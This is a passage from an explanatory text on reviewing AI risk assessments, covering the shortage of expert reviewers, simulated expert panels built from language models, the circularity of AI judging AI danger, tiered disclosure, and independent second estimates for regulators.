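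As participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted, few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biology, so finding enough reviewers may be difficult. Some researchers hope that language models can make up for the shortage. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate panels of simulated experts, and mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems is circular. A developer that used its own model for this would still have a conflict of interest, and the model's errors about itself might be hard to notice.

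Publishing everything would be unwise, because a detailed model of a cyberattack could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues favour different levels of disclosure. The public could see the broad scenarios, their weights and the overall result, and only reviewers would see the technical details.

For the most important decisions, a regulator could also have a second team build its own logic tree from the same evidence, without seeing the developer's weights. If the developer's mean is 1% and the second team's is 6%, the regulator cannot apply a 2% limit until the teams find which branches account for the difference.
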